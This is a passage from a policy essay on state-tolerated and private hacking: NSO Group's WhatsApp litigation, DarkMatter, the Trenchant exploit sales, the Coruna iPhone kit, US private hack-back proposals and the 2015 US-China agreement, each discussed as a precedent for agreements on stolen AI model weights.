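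In October 2025, Recorded Future forecast that Russia would move against more money launderers and hosting companies over the next six to twelve months, but would take no decisive action against hackers with intelligence value. The following August, the FSB arrested more than 20 people in raids on illegal cryptocurrency exchanges, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Raids Moscow City Crypto Exchanges Accused of Laundering Stolen Cash* (2026). In November, Russian police detained members of a phishing group called "Vasya Grek", Vedomosti's *Полиция задержала хакеров из группировки «Вася Грек»* (2026) reported. The raids match the forecast. The phishing arrests do little to test it, because the group had attacked Russian companies as well as foreign ones, which might lead any police force to act.

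Criminals seem to have decided for themselves whom they can safely attack. Ransomware operators have long barred their affiliates from targeting Russia and its neighbours. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen them exclude the BRICS countries, which include China. These rules would let a gang steal a model from an American laboratory but not from a Chinese one. A US-China pact would not bind Russia. Washington and Beijing could try to stop their own companies and agencies from buying the stolen copy, but neither could arrest the thieves while they stayed in Russia.

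Some Russian hackers leave Russia and are arrested abroad. Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand extradited three Russians accused of cybercrime to the United States between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Having worked for the FSB doesn't guarantee safety abroad either. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes the arrest of Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee who now faces up to ten years in an American prison. Obrezko appears to have been careless, and Eckel considers such arrests relatively rare.

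## Western spyware firms, hired operators and exploit makers

The Chinese government denies using companies such as i-Soon to hack foreigners. By contrast, offensive vendors in Israel, the United States and Europe tend to advertise their government connections, because permission from one state and orders from another make their business lawful. These vendors are private firms that sell intrusion tools or services, mostly to governments. NSO Group, the best known of them, even asked American courts to treat it as its customers' agent. It lost, but the attempt shows how a private hacking company can present itself as part of a state when that helps.

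### What vendors sell, and to whom they answer

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A modern phone has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a sequence of exploits, called an exploit chain. One exploit might run the attacker's code inside the web browser, another might escape the closed-off area where the browser runs, and a third might take control of the operating system.

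Some vendors sell exploits or exploit chains to agencies that have their own hackers. Others sell a finished system that lets a police officer with no technical training enter a phone number and read the owner's messages. A few supply people, often former intelligence officers, to hack for the customer.

Most vendors need an export licence. Forty-two countries coordinate their controls on weapons and sensitive technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which added intrusion software to its control list in 2013. Israel isn't a member but controls much the same goods. Under its 2007 defence export law, a company needs the defence ministry's permission to market a controlled product abroad and again to deliver it, so the ministry knows who the customers are and can refuse them. In late 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries eligible for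 cyber exports from 102 to 37. American law treats some hacking work for a foreign government as a defence service, so an American who does it abroad needs a State Department licence even if no product crosses a border.

In the contract, the government also typically promises to use the spyware only against terrorists and serious criminals, and the vendor keeps the right to cut the government off. This threat is serious because phone makers keep fixing the flaws the spyware relies on, so it soon becomes useless without updates. But the vendor often learns of abuse only when a journalist or researcher finds the spyware on a victim's phone.

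NSO defends its business by saying that it sells only to vetted government agencies, that Israel approves each export, and that customers choose the targets and operate the system. It argues that the police need such tools because terrorists and child abusers use encrypted messages. NSO has reported having 60 customer agencies in 40 countries, and it disclosed in the WhatsApp lawsuit that it had cut off ten customers for abuse.

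This defence has some merit, since a government that couldn't buy from NSO might turn to a less scrupulous vendor or hire its own hackers. But the ministry that approves the exports also has diplomatic reasons to do so, because new allies welcome access to spyware. The defence also implies that states bear much of the responsibility. If a state licenses the sale, a state pays for the tool and a state picks the target, then the answers to most of the four questions about a thief's ties to government point to a state, even though private engineers built everything.

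### NSO Group asks for its customers' immunity

In spring 2019, someone used NSO's Pegasus spyware against about 1,400 users of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The attack was "zero-click", meaning it worked without any action by the victim. WhatsApp and outside researchers identified at least 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights activists and other members of civil society. WhatsApp sued NSO in California that October.

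States generally can't be sued in one another's courts, and their officials have similar protection for what they do on the state's behalf. NSO argued that it should have the same immunity as a foreign official, because foreign governments had used Pegasus for official purposes and NSO had acted as their agent. If the courts had agreed, a vendor whose customer was a government couldn't have been sued in an American court for breaking into an American company's servers.

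Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected NSO's claim of immunity in July 2020, and an appeals court upheld her decision in November 2021. The appeals judges relied on a 1976 statute that defines a foreign state to include government organs and companies in which a foreign state owns most of the shares. NSO was neither, and its customers' use of the product couldn't change that. Because Congress had already defined which organisations qualify, the judges held that a private company could not claim the separate immunity of officials.

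NSO appealed to the Supreme Court, which asked the US government for its opinion. In November 2022, the government's lawyers recommended that the Court let the decision stand, though they would not endorse the view that a private company could never qualify for immunity. They noted that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim and that NSO had not named the states it said it had worked for. In January 2023, the Court declined to hear the case.

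NSO's government customers could have strengthened its position by telling the court that it had acted for them, but they would have had to admit to the hacking. Governments want secrecy when they buy from a vendor, and that secrecy left NSO unable to show that it was anybody's agent. A Chinese contractor on trial abroad would face the same difficulty if its ministry disowned it.

The ruling settles whether NSO can be sued in the United States, but not whether a state is responsible for what NSO did. NSO could still fall outside Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which depends on whether the actor had lawful authority from a state. The company had an Israeli licence and government customers, and could argue that either gave it that authority. WhatsApp would presumably reply that no state had lawful authority to break into its servers. The same intrusion may therefore count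 as a private act under immunity law and a state act under an international agreement.

### The damages, the blacklist and the failed contempt motion

The case then turned to who had done the hacking. NSO maintained that its customers operated Pegasus. WhatsApp's lawyers replied, in filings unsealed in November 2024, that a customer only entered a phone number and pressed a button marked "Install", and NSO's system did the rest. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a break-in may require both a government to choose the victim and a company's software and servers to carry it out.

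Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp in December 2024. She also faulted NSO for withholding its source code, which the company had offered to show only in Israel and only to Israeli citizens. The Guardian reported in 2024, citing leaked documents, that Israeli officials had seized files from NSO's offices in 2020 to keep them from WhatsApp's lawyers. If the report is right, Israel gave NSO considerable practical protection after American judges had refused it formal protection.

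In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that in October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million, and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again. She had limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, which made the total $4,447,190, the figure given in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

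The ban was the more serious part for NSO. The company told the judge that the ban could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. NSO appealed in November 2025, and the next month Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal, partly because she found the appeal unlikely to succeed. The appeal challenges her rulings on liability and damages as well as the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal in May 2026.

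The United States had already acted against NSO in November 2021, when the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. American companies need a licence to sell controlled technology to anyone on the list, and the department's default is to refuse licences for sales to NSO. The United States thus treated a company licensed by a close ally as a threat to its own interests. In October 2025, NSO confirmed that an American investment group had bought a controlling stake, and said it would stay in Israel under the defence ministry's supervision.

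NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). That month Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said WhatsApp had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links.

On 16 October, Hamilton refused to hold the spyware maker in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp relied entirely on testimony from one Meta security engineer, which Hamilton found fell short of "clear and convincing evidence". She wrote that the plaintiffs "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail they provided. Companies often hold back such detail because it would show attackers how defenders caught them. An AI company that accused someone of stealing its weights would face the same choice, and might have to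 reveal its detection methods to the people it was accusing.

### DarkMatter and the Americans who hacked for the Emirates

Some Western firms have supplied hackers rather than selling a system as NSO does. In the early 2010s CyberPoint, a security company in Baltimore, recruited former American intelligence staff to help the United Arab Emirates build a surveillance unit. The team called its work Project Raven. CyberPoint held State Department licences, which required it to follow American export law and to avoid targeting Americans.

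Around the end of 2015 the Emirates moved the work to DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and told the Americans they could join it or go home. Several joined for higher pay. DarkMatter's team used a tool called Karma that could extract data from an iPhone without its owner doing anything. Former members told Reuters in 2019 that the targets included activists, journalists, the emir of Qatar and some Americans.

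The former members also said that Americans found the weaknesses and prepared the attack, and an Emirati usually pressed the button to launch it. This was meant to let the Americans deny that they had hacked anyone. NSO relies on much the same division of work when it argues that its customers operate Pegasus, except that software does the Americans' part.

In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced a settlement with three former DarkMatter managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. Prosecutors had accused them of providing defence services without a licence and of conspiring to hack computers. The three agreed to pay a combined $1,685,000, give up any security clearances and accept limits on their future work. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. The men accepted responsibility for the facts in the agreement,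 which makes the evidence stronger than in the i-Soon indictment, although no jury heard it.

The department described the men as hackers for hire, but the Emirates' intelligence service had supplied the targets and received the results, so by any ordinary reading they were hacking for a state. Prosecutors have charged Chinese police officers and Russian intelligence officers in similar cases, but they did not charge any Emirati official, probably in part because the Emirates is an American partner. American licensing law also gave prosecutors a way to punish the men without accusing the government that employed them.

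Much of the men's work stayed nearly the same when they changed employers, but they lost American permission to do it. They had Emirati authority throughout, so they might never have counted as non-state actors under Resolution 1540, whose test accepts the lawful authority of any state.

DarkMatter is the closest Western parallel to i-Soon, because its staff broke into accounts and collected what they found. But there is no public evidence that it stole data and then looked for buyers. It had one main customer, which told it what to collect.

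### Peter Williams sells Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant, a more secretive vendor, is part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. It looks for zero-day flaws and builds exploits for intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, Trenchant's general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s before joining one of the two companies that later became Trenchant.

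Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to a Russian broker. Court papers called the buyer "Company 3", but CyberScoop noticed that details prosecutors read aloud at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero. In 2023 Operation Zero openly advertised up to $20 million for exploits that could take over an iPhone or Android phone, and said the end user would be a non-NATO country.

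Williams received much smaller sums. He signed written contracts worth up to $4 million, with a payment for each exploit and further instalments for support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He actually received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or a little over $160,000 per item. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* reports that he earned more than that from his employer, Trenchant, which paid him over $2.25 million in the same years, so a high salary evidently does not guarantee that a senior employee won't steal.

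In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and the company put Williams in charge of finding the leak. The inquiry ended with the company firing one of his subordinates. Williams let that person take the blame and kept stealing, even while meeting FBI agents about the investigation. According to another of Zetter's headlines, he kept selling after learning that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold. By then he had no control over where his exploits went, and he probably never had any.

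Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. The judge later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution to Trenchant and its parent. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, which the Justice Department gives as the company's loss. Zetter traces that figure to a rough estimate by Williams himself, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much.

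The United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, on the day of the sentencing. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) notes that this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets foreigners who steal American trade secrets, and that the sanctions also covered an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says Operation Zero publicly advertises the Russian government as a customer.

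It is less clear whether the Russian government received these particular exploits. The US Treasury Department said only that Operation Zero had resold them to "at least one unauthorized user" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm*, 2026). Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified government ones, that the broker also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors couldn't show that Williams knew of or intended a sale to any government. Williams may not have intended such a sale, but the company he sold to named the Russian government in its advertising.

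Stolen exploits are probably the closest parallel to stolen model weights in any of these cases. Both are files that a private company spends heavily to create and tries to keep secret, and a buyer can use them immediately. Williams needed no malware to steal the exploits because his job gave him access to them. If an employee of an AI company copied its weights and sold them through a similar broker, the thief and the first buyer would both be private. Investigators would have to trace the weights through at least one more sale to reach a state, and the broker would have good reason not to identify the customer.

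### Coruna, from a vendor's customer to criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces how a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna passed through several unrelated groups in 2025, some of them spies and some thieves. The kit's 23 exploits formed five complete chains and worked on iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. By the time Google saw the kit, owners could protect themselves by installing the latest update.

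In February 2025, Google's analysts captured part of an exploit chain that a customer of a surveillance company was using in narrowly targeted attacks. They did not name the customer or the company. That summer, they found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial equipment makers. A suspected Russian espionage group had set the code to attack only selected iPhone users in one area.

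At the end of the year, the kit turned up on a large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. A profit-seeking group operating from China was now using it on anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone, wherever they were. The malware it installed searched for bank details and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency accounts, and had add-ons for 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. Google learned the name Coruna because the group had carelessly left a version online that included the developers' code names.

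Google says it doesn't know how the kit spread, but that the case suggests a market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another example the group found soon afterwards, an iPhone exploit chain that several surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers had used in separate campaigns since at least November 2025.

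The evidence for Coruna's origin is uneven. iVerify, a phone security company that had been studying the kit independently, concluded in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that the United States built it and that somebody later leaked or stole it. The company's Rocky Cole was slightly more cautious in an interview with WIRED, calling the tools "very likely" American (quoted in Schneier, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, 2026). He cited their cost and their resemblance to code that others have publicly attributed to the US government. The developers also wrote their notes in native English, which points to an English-speaking country but not to a particular one.

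Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found further evidence of a well-funded developer. According to a summary by daily.dev (2026), one of Coruna's exploits is an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' phones in 2023. Russia's FSB blamed the United States for that campaign at the time, but Kaspersky did not. The shared exploit shows that the code has a common source, but it doesn't show who paid for it.

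The link to Trenchant is weaker. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. The TechCrunch passage, as reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says both knew about the company's iPhone tools. They spoke anonymously, and neither Google nor the US government has confirmed their account. The claim is plausible because Trenchant's business was building such exploits, but it isn't established.

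Williams may have leaked Coruna, but that is only a guess. He worked at the right company in the right years, and sold to a Russian broker before suspected Russian spies began to use the kit. But prosecutors have not said publicly which exploits he sold, and Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built 'Coruna' iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that how the kit escaped remains unclear. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian, so a sale by Williams to a Russian buyer would explain at most part of how the kit spread.

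Whoever leaked Coruna, investigators can now learn no more about an attacker's identity from its use than they could from the use of QTFY's shared platform. To tell a spy from a gang seeking cryptocurrency, they would have to look at the servers, the choice of victims and the malware installed at the end.

### Selling tools and selling stolen data

Western vendors differ from the Chinese contractors mainly in what they sell. NSO and Trenchant sell tools, while i-Soon also sold stolen data, some of it taken before anyone had asked for it. This affects who chooses the victims, because a vendor that makes its money from software has no use for a ministry's or a church's emails and so has little reason to break in on its own initiative. Exploit makers do look for flaws before they have a buyer, but nobody loses data until a customer uses the exploit.

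Whether a firm sells hacking tools or steals data to order is a difference of business model more than nationality. China's i-Soon also sold tools to the police, and Americans at DarkMatter stole data to order. Selling tools can do as much harm as stealing data. The journalists and activists targeted by Pegasus customers would have been no worse off if the vendor had stolen their messages itself and sold them to the same government.

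A more substantial difference is that courts and regulators can hold Western contractors to account. WhatsApp sued NSO in open court and won, American prosecutors made the DarkMatter managers pay penalties, and Williams is in prison, though for stealing from a vendor rather than for hacking anyone with its products. There is no comparable public record of a Chinese contractor answering to a Chinese court for hacking foreigners. Still, the penalties fell on the vendors and their staff. The governments that used Pegasus against WhatsApp's users have paid nothing, and most have never admitted using it.

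Licensing also makes it harder for a government to claim ignorance. Beijing can say that it was "not aware" of i-Soon, but Israel's defence ministry approved NSO's exports and could have stopped them. Two states may therefore be involved in a spyware attack, one that allowed the sale and another that chose the target. If a government customer used licensed spyware to steal model weights, the victim could blame that government for the theft and could also reasonably complain to the one that licensed the sale. A pact that covered only non-state theft might not apply to either government.

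### American plans to let companies hack abroad

The United States is preparing to let private companies do some of the hacking. American law long allowed a company to defend its own network, but the company risked prosecution if it broke into an attacker's computers. The law firm Crowell & Moring traces this distinction to the main anti-hacking statute and a 2015 law on sharing information about threats.

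Some members of Congress want to revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private ships attack and capture enemy vessels in wartime. The United States last used them in the War of 1812, according to The National (2026). Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in August 2025 to license private hackers to act against foreign cybercriminals. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025) describes the targets as "criminal syndicates backed by foreign governments", which mixes state and non-state actors.

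A broader bill from Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett followed on 15 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would let the president commission private people or companies to disrupt the systems of a "designated cyberthreat" abroad and seize its assets, including cryptocurrency. Those commissioned could use malware, but would have to post a bond, keep a log of their activities for at least five years and avoid knowingly attacking Americans. The president could pay bounties out of the money they recovered.

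The bill covers criminals and could also cover government agencies, because a designated cyberthreat can be any foreign "individual, group, or entity" that carries out or sponsors attacks on Americans. That seems intended, since the Office of Sen. Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Lee's hope that "digital privateers" will raid foreign adversaries as well as cartels and cybercriminals.

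The bill would also bar lawsuits against a licensed hacker for anything the letter expressly authorises. NSO asked American courts for similar protection and didn't get it. The bill's protection would apply only in American courts, though. A Chinese or European court could follow the reasoning in the WhatsApp case and decide that an American privateer is a private company, whatever its government has authorised.

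Neither bill has become law. PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, lists the Senate version only as introduced. Both will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. In *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier (2026) read this as a call to let companies counterattack, which he thought "an incredibly dumb idea". Schneier argues that counterattacks belong to war, and that in peacetime they amount to private people taking the law into their own hands.

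The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, directs the government to create a programme in which vetted American companies hack, spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

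A company can propose targets and make commercial agreements to get information from other businesses about the criminals attacking them. So a firm may find a target, make the case for hacking it and then do the job, as i-Soon did when it looked for work. The difference is that an American official has to agree before the break-in. The memorandum also describes the work as conducted "on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government", so Washington would have trouble disowning it.

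The programme may hit the wrong target. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings that it could cause escalation and mistakes about who is behind an attack. The memorandum's definition of a target adds to these worries. A foreign group qualifies unless it is an "institutional part" of a government or "wholly operated" under a government's direction. Officials are to assume it is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection.

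i-Soon would probably qualify. It was a private company, and since prosecutors allege that it hacked partly on its own initiative, no government wholly directed it. APT41's moonlighters and QTFY might qualify for similar reasons. An American company with federal approval could therefore attack a contractor as a criminal gang and find that it had attacked a supplier of the Ministry of State Security, perhaps in the middle of a job.

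Stolen AI models could come within the programme. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists economic espionage as a common example of the crimes the programme targets, and the permitted operations include destroying information on someone else's computers. If a Chinese contractor stole a model's weights, the US government might let an American company break in and delete them. Any copies elsewhere would remain, and the Chinese government might regard the operation as an American attack on a Chinese firm, even if the US government considered it law enforcement.

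The programme's operating procedures were due by 11 October, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still arranging for people to lead the programme and had not decided how to pay companies or what protection to give them. The directors must send the White House a first report by early February 2027.

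China could adopt the American definition word for word. The participating companies will have ordinary customers as well as federal contracts, so the US government will not "wholly" operate them either. If one of them were caught inside a Chinese network, a Chinese official applying the definition could conclude that it was a private criminal group, even if it had written federal approval for the operation.

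## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an agreement on stolen AI models is a promise about trade secrets that US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping made in September 2015. It banned hacking that a government carried out or backed for commercial gain and left private thieves to the police, which makes it almost the reverse of a pact on non-state hackers. Enforcing it still required someone to work out who was behind a break-in, and the 2026 talks would have to solve the same problem.

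### What the presidents promised

Obama announced the agreement on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. He said in remarks published by the Obama administration (2015) that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces the White House fact sheet, which extends the ban to trade secrets and other confidential business information. The ban covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

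The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to act against malicious activity "emanating from their territory", and to report back on the results. These commitments applied whether or not a government was behind the activity, but only as far as each country's laws allowed. The agreement was not a treaty. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for the US Congress by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, describes an agreement in principle whose details the White House released soon after the visit.

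### What "knowingly" leaves out

A government "conducts" the theft of trade secrets when it orders its own officers to steal them, and "knowingly supports" it when it pays a company to steal them. Hacking on speculation is harder to classify. When i-Soon stole emails and then offered them to a ministry, the ministry had not supported the theft before it happened. Its officials could say they had bought information rather than supported a break-in, even if everyone involved expected the purchase to encourage another one.

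The wording also leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. If a provincial MSS office knows that its contractor is stealing from an American company but nobody in Beijing does, the Chinese government has broken its promise only if "government" includes the provincial office. Tolerating theft also may not count as supporting it, since police who know about a hacker and do nothing have given no money, tools or orders.

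The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may have encouraged China to make its later operations easier to deny (CNAS, 2018). An official who hires hackers through a front company and asks few questions can deny knowledge more convincingly than one who keeps proper records.

Still, the drafters had a reason to include the word "knowingly". Without it, a government would break the agreement whenever a supplier it paid for legitimate work also stole secrets on the side. Few governments could promise this would never happen, and the United States has many contractors of its own.

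If American officials told Beijing that a particular company was stealing and a ministry kept paying it, the ministry could no longer claim it didn't know. But the victim would have to decide how much evidence to reveal, as WhatsApp had to in its case against NSO.

### Why the purpose of a theft is hard to prove

The purpose clause allowed both countries to keep spying for national security. Obama said the United States did not hack for commercial gain, and the clause turned that claim into a rule for both countries.

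It suited China less well. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China's concept of national security explicitly includes economic security. The publication also gives a rare example of a clear commercial purpose. In 2012 the Chinese state-owned oil company CNOOC asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to strengthen its negotiating position.

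Investigators seldom find such a request. They usually know what the hackers took but have to guess why. FireEye, the American security company that first described APT41, considered this problem in *Redline Drawn* (2016). Its analysts often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security or economic ends equally well. They concluded that nobody could confidently classify such a theft without seeing how the recipient used the data.

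Model weights would be an extreme case, because a ministry could use one copy of a stolen model to look for software flaws while a company used another to write commercial software. Under the 2015 wording, a government accused of the theft could say it had wanted the model for defence, and nothing in the file would disprove that.

### The fall in intrusions

The best-known evidence on compliance is FireEye's count of network compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. FireEye reviewed activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting Chinese interests, and found 262 compromises. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the other 80 were in 25 other countries.

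FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a drop of over 90%. In June 2016, security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

FireEye's figures cannot show that by themselves. They cover break-ins of every kind, including espionage that the agreement allowed, and the company could see only what its customers and investigations revealed. The counts for the last few months may also be too low, since victims often discover an intrusion long after it begins. FCW's comparison of 60 to 70 active groups in 2013 with 13 in 2015-16 exaggerates the change, because the 13 are only those that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, even though other groups were active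 elsewhere.

Some hackers had changed targets. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky told Reuters that a group called Mirage, or APT15, seemed to have stopped attacking the American energy industry and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. FireEye described another group that gave up American victims but kept breaking into American servers, presumably to attack others from them. That group later compromised organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

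Even so, a drop this large is unlikely to be only an artefact of the sample. American companies probably did suffer fewer Chinese break-ins in early 2016 than two years earlier.

### Did the agreement cause it?

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their announcement. FireEye therefore treated the agreement as one event among many, and attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption drive, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. American intelligence officials largely agreed, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

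In a passage quoted in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, the researcher Adam Segal explained how an anti-corruption drive could reduce hacking. He wrote that many hackers had been attacking companies for private gain after work, using infrastructure they had built during official hours. Xi's campaign against the misuse of state resources caught them along with other corrupt officials. At the same time, the PLA was consolidating its cyber forces and tightening control over them.

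If Segal is right, some of what Americans had counted as state theft was moonlighting. The campaign would also show that China can suppress moonlighting when its leaders have their own reasons to. But soldiers have commanders who can discipline them, unlike a private contractor with dozens of customers.

The dates fit some of these causes better than others. Xi launched the anti-corruption drive by early 2013, in time to affect hacking in 2014. The main reorganisation of the PLA's cyber forces came on 31 December 2015, about 18 months after the number of intrusions began to fall. The reorganisation could have kept the numbers down, but it can't have started the decline unless officers changed their behaviour well in advance.

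American pressure could also explain the decline. On 19 May 2014, US prosecutors charged five PLA officers with commercial espionage, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. The decline in FireEye's data starts at about that time. FireEye saw another drop just before Xi's 2015 visit, when Washington was openly preparing sanctions, and suspected that China had arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment. Diplomacy may still have helped, even though the decline began before the agreement. Beijing may have responded to threats first and then promised something it was already doing.

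### The theft continued, at a lower level

By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In July, US intelligence agencies reported that China was still stealing from American companies but "at lower volumes" than before 2015, according to *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018). In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Both statements can be true, since even a reduced level of theft would break the agreement.

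In April of that year, CNAS had found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. This was partly because the terms made a breach hard to prove. An accuser had to show that a theft had occurred, that a government had conducted or knowingly supported it, and that its purpose was commercial, and the evidence for the last two was mostly in China.

### Did the work move to contractors?

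The Council on Foreign Relations offers a less charitable explanation for the quiet period. It suggests that Beijing may have planned all along to move commercial espionage from the PLA's "relatively noisy" hackers to more skilled operators in the MSS, and used the agreement to get diplomatic credit for the change. Two American indictments are the usual evidence that private companies took over some of this espionage.

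The first concerns Boyusec, an internet security company in Guangzhou. In November 2017 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two of its founders, Wu Yingzhuo and Dong Hao, and an employee, Xia Lei. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* describes a conspiracy that ran from at least 2011 to May 2017. According to the department, in about 2011 the hackers set the email account of a prominent Moody's Analytics employee to forward every message to them, and in 2015 they took about 407 gigabytes of commercial data from Siemens.

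The dates make Trimble, the third victim, the most relevant here. The company was developing a satellite navigation system to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. Between December 2015 and March 2016, Wu and others allegedly stole at least 275 megabytes of data from it, including trade secrets that could have saved a competitor millions of dollars in research. If the allegation is accurate, the theft began within about three months of the agreement and ended before security executives told Reuters that China seemed to be complying.

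Shinabarger (2017), in *Prosecutors Charge Chinese Nationals with Hacking Three U.S. Companies*, notes that prosecutors did not treat the Boyusec case as state-sponsored hacking, although the company was affiliated with the PLA. Recorded Future had concluded six months before the charges that Boyusec's customer was the MSS. Unless that conclusion was right, the case does not support the view that hacking moved from the PLA to the MSS.

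The APT10 charges of December 2018 have a clearer link to the MSS. Prosecutors accused Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for Huaying Haitai in Tianjin, of hacking "in association with" the ministry's Tianjin bureau. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, starting in about 2006 their group broke into the computers of more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data.

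Starting in 2014 or earlier, the group also attacked managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems. The hackers allegedly broke into a provider, stole its administrators' passwords and used them to enter its clients' networks. They then routed one client's data through another client's computers on its way out. An intruder with a valid password is hard to notice, so a campaign like this could have continued while the number of detected break-ins fell.

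Neither case shows work moving to contractors because of the agreement. Boyusec's alleged thefts began at least four years before it, and APT10's about nine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes charges over hacking from 2011 to 2018. Contractors were evidently stealing commercial secrets well before 2015 and continued afterwards.

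The PLA's share of commercial hacking probably fell. According to The Strategist, the Third Department, the PLA's signals intelligence arm, likely turned away from commercial hacking as the armed forces concentrated on preparing for war. To use invented numbers, if the PLA had carried out 60 of 70 monthly intrusions and the MSS's contractors the other ten, the contractors' share would have risen from 14% to 100% once the PLA stopped, even if they made no additional break-ins.

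Ministries may also have given contractors some of the PLA's old assignments. The indictments don't describe this, but they are a poor sample because prosecutors charge only people they can identify and are willing to name.

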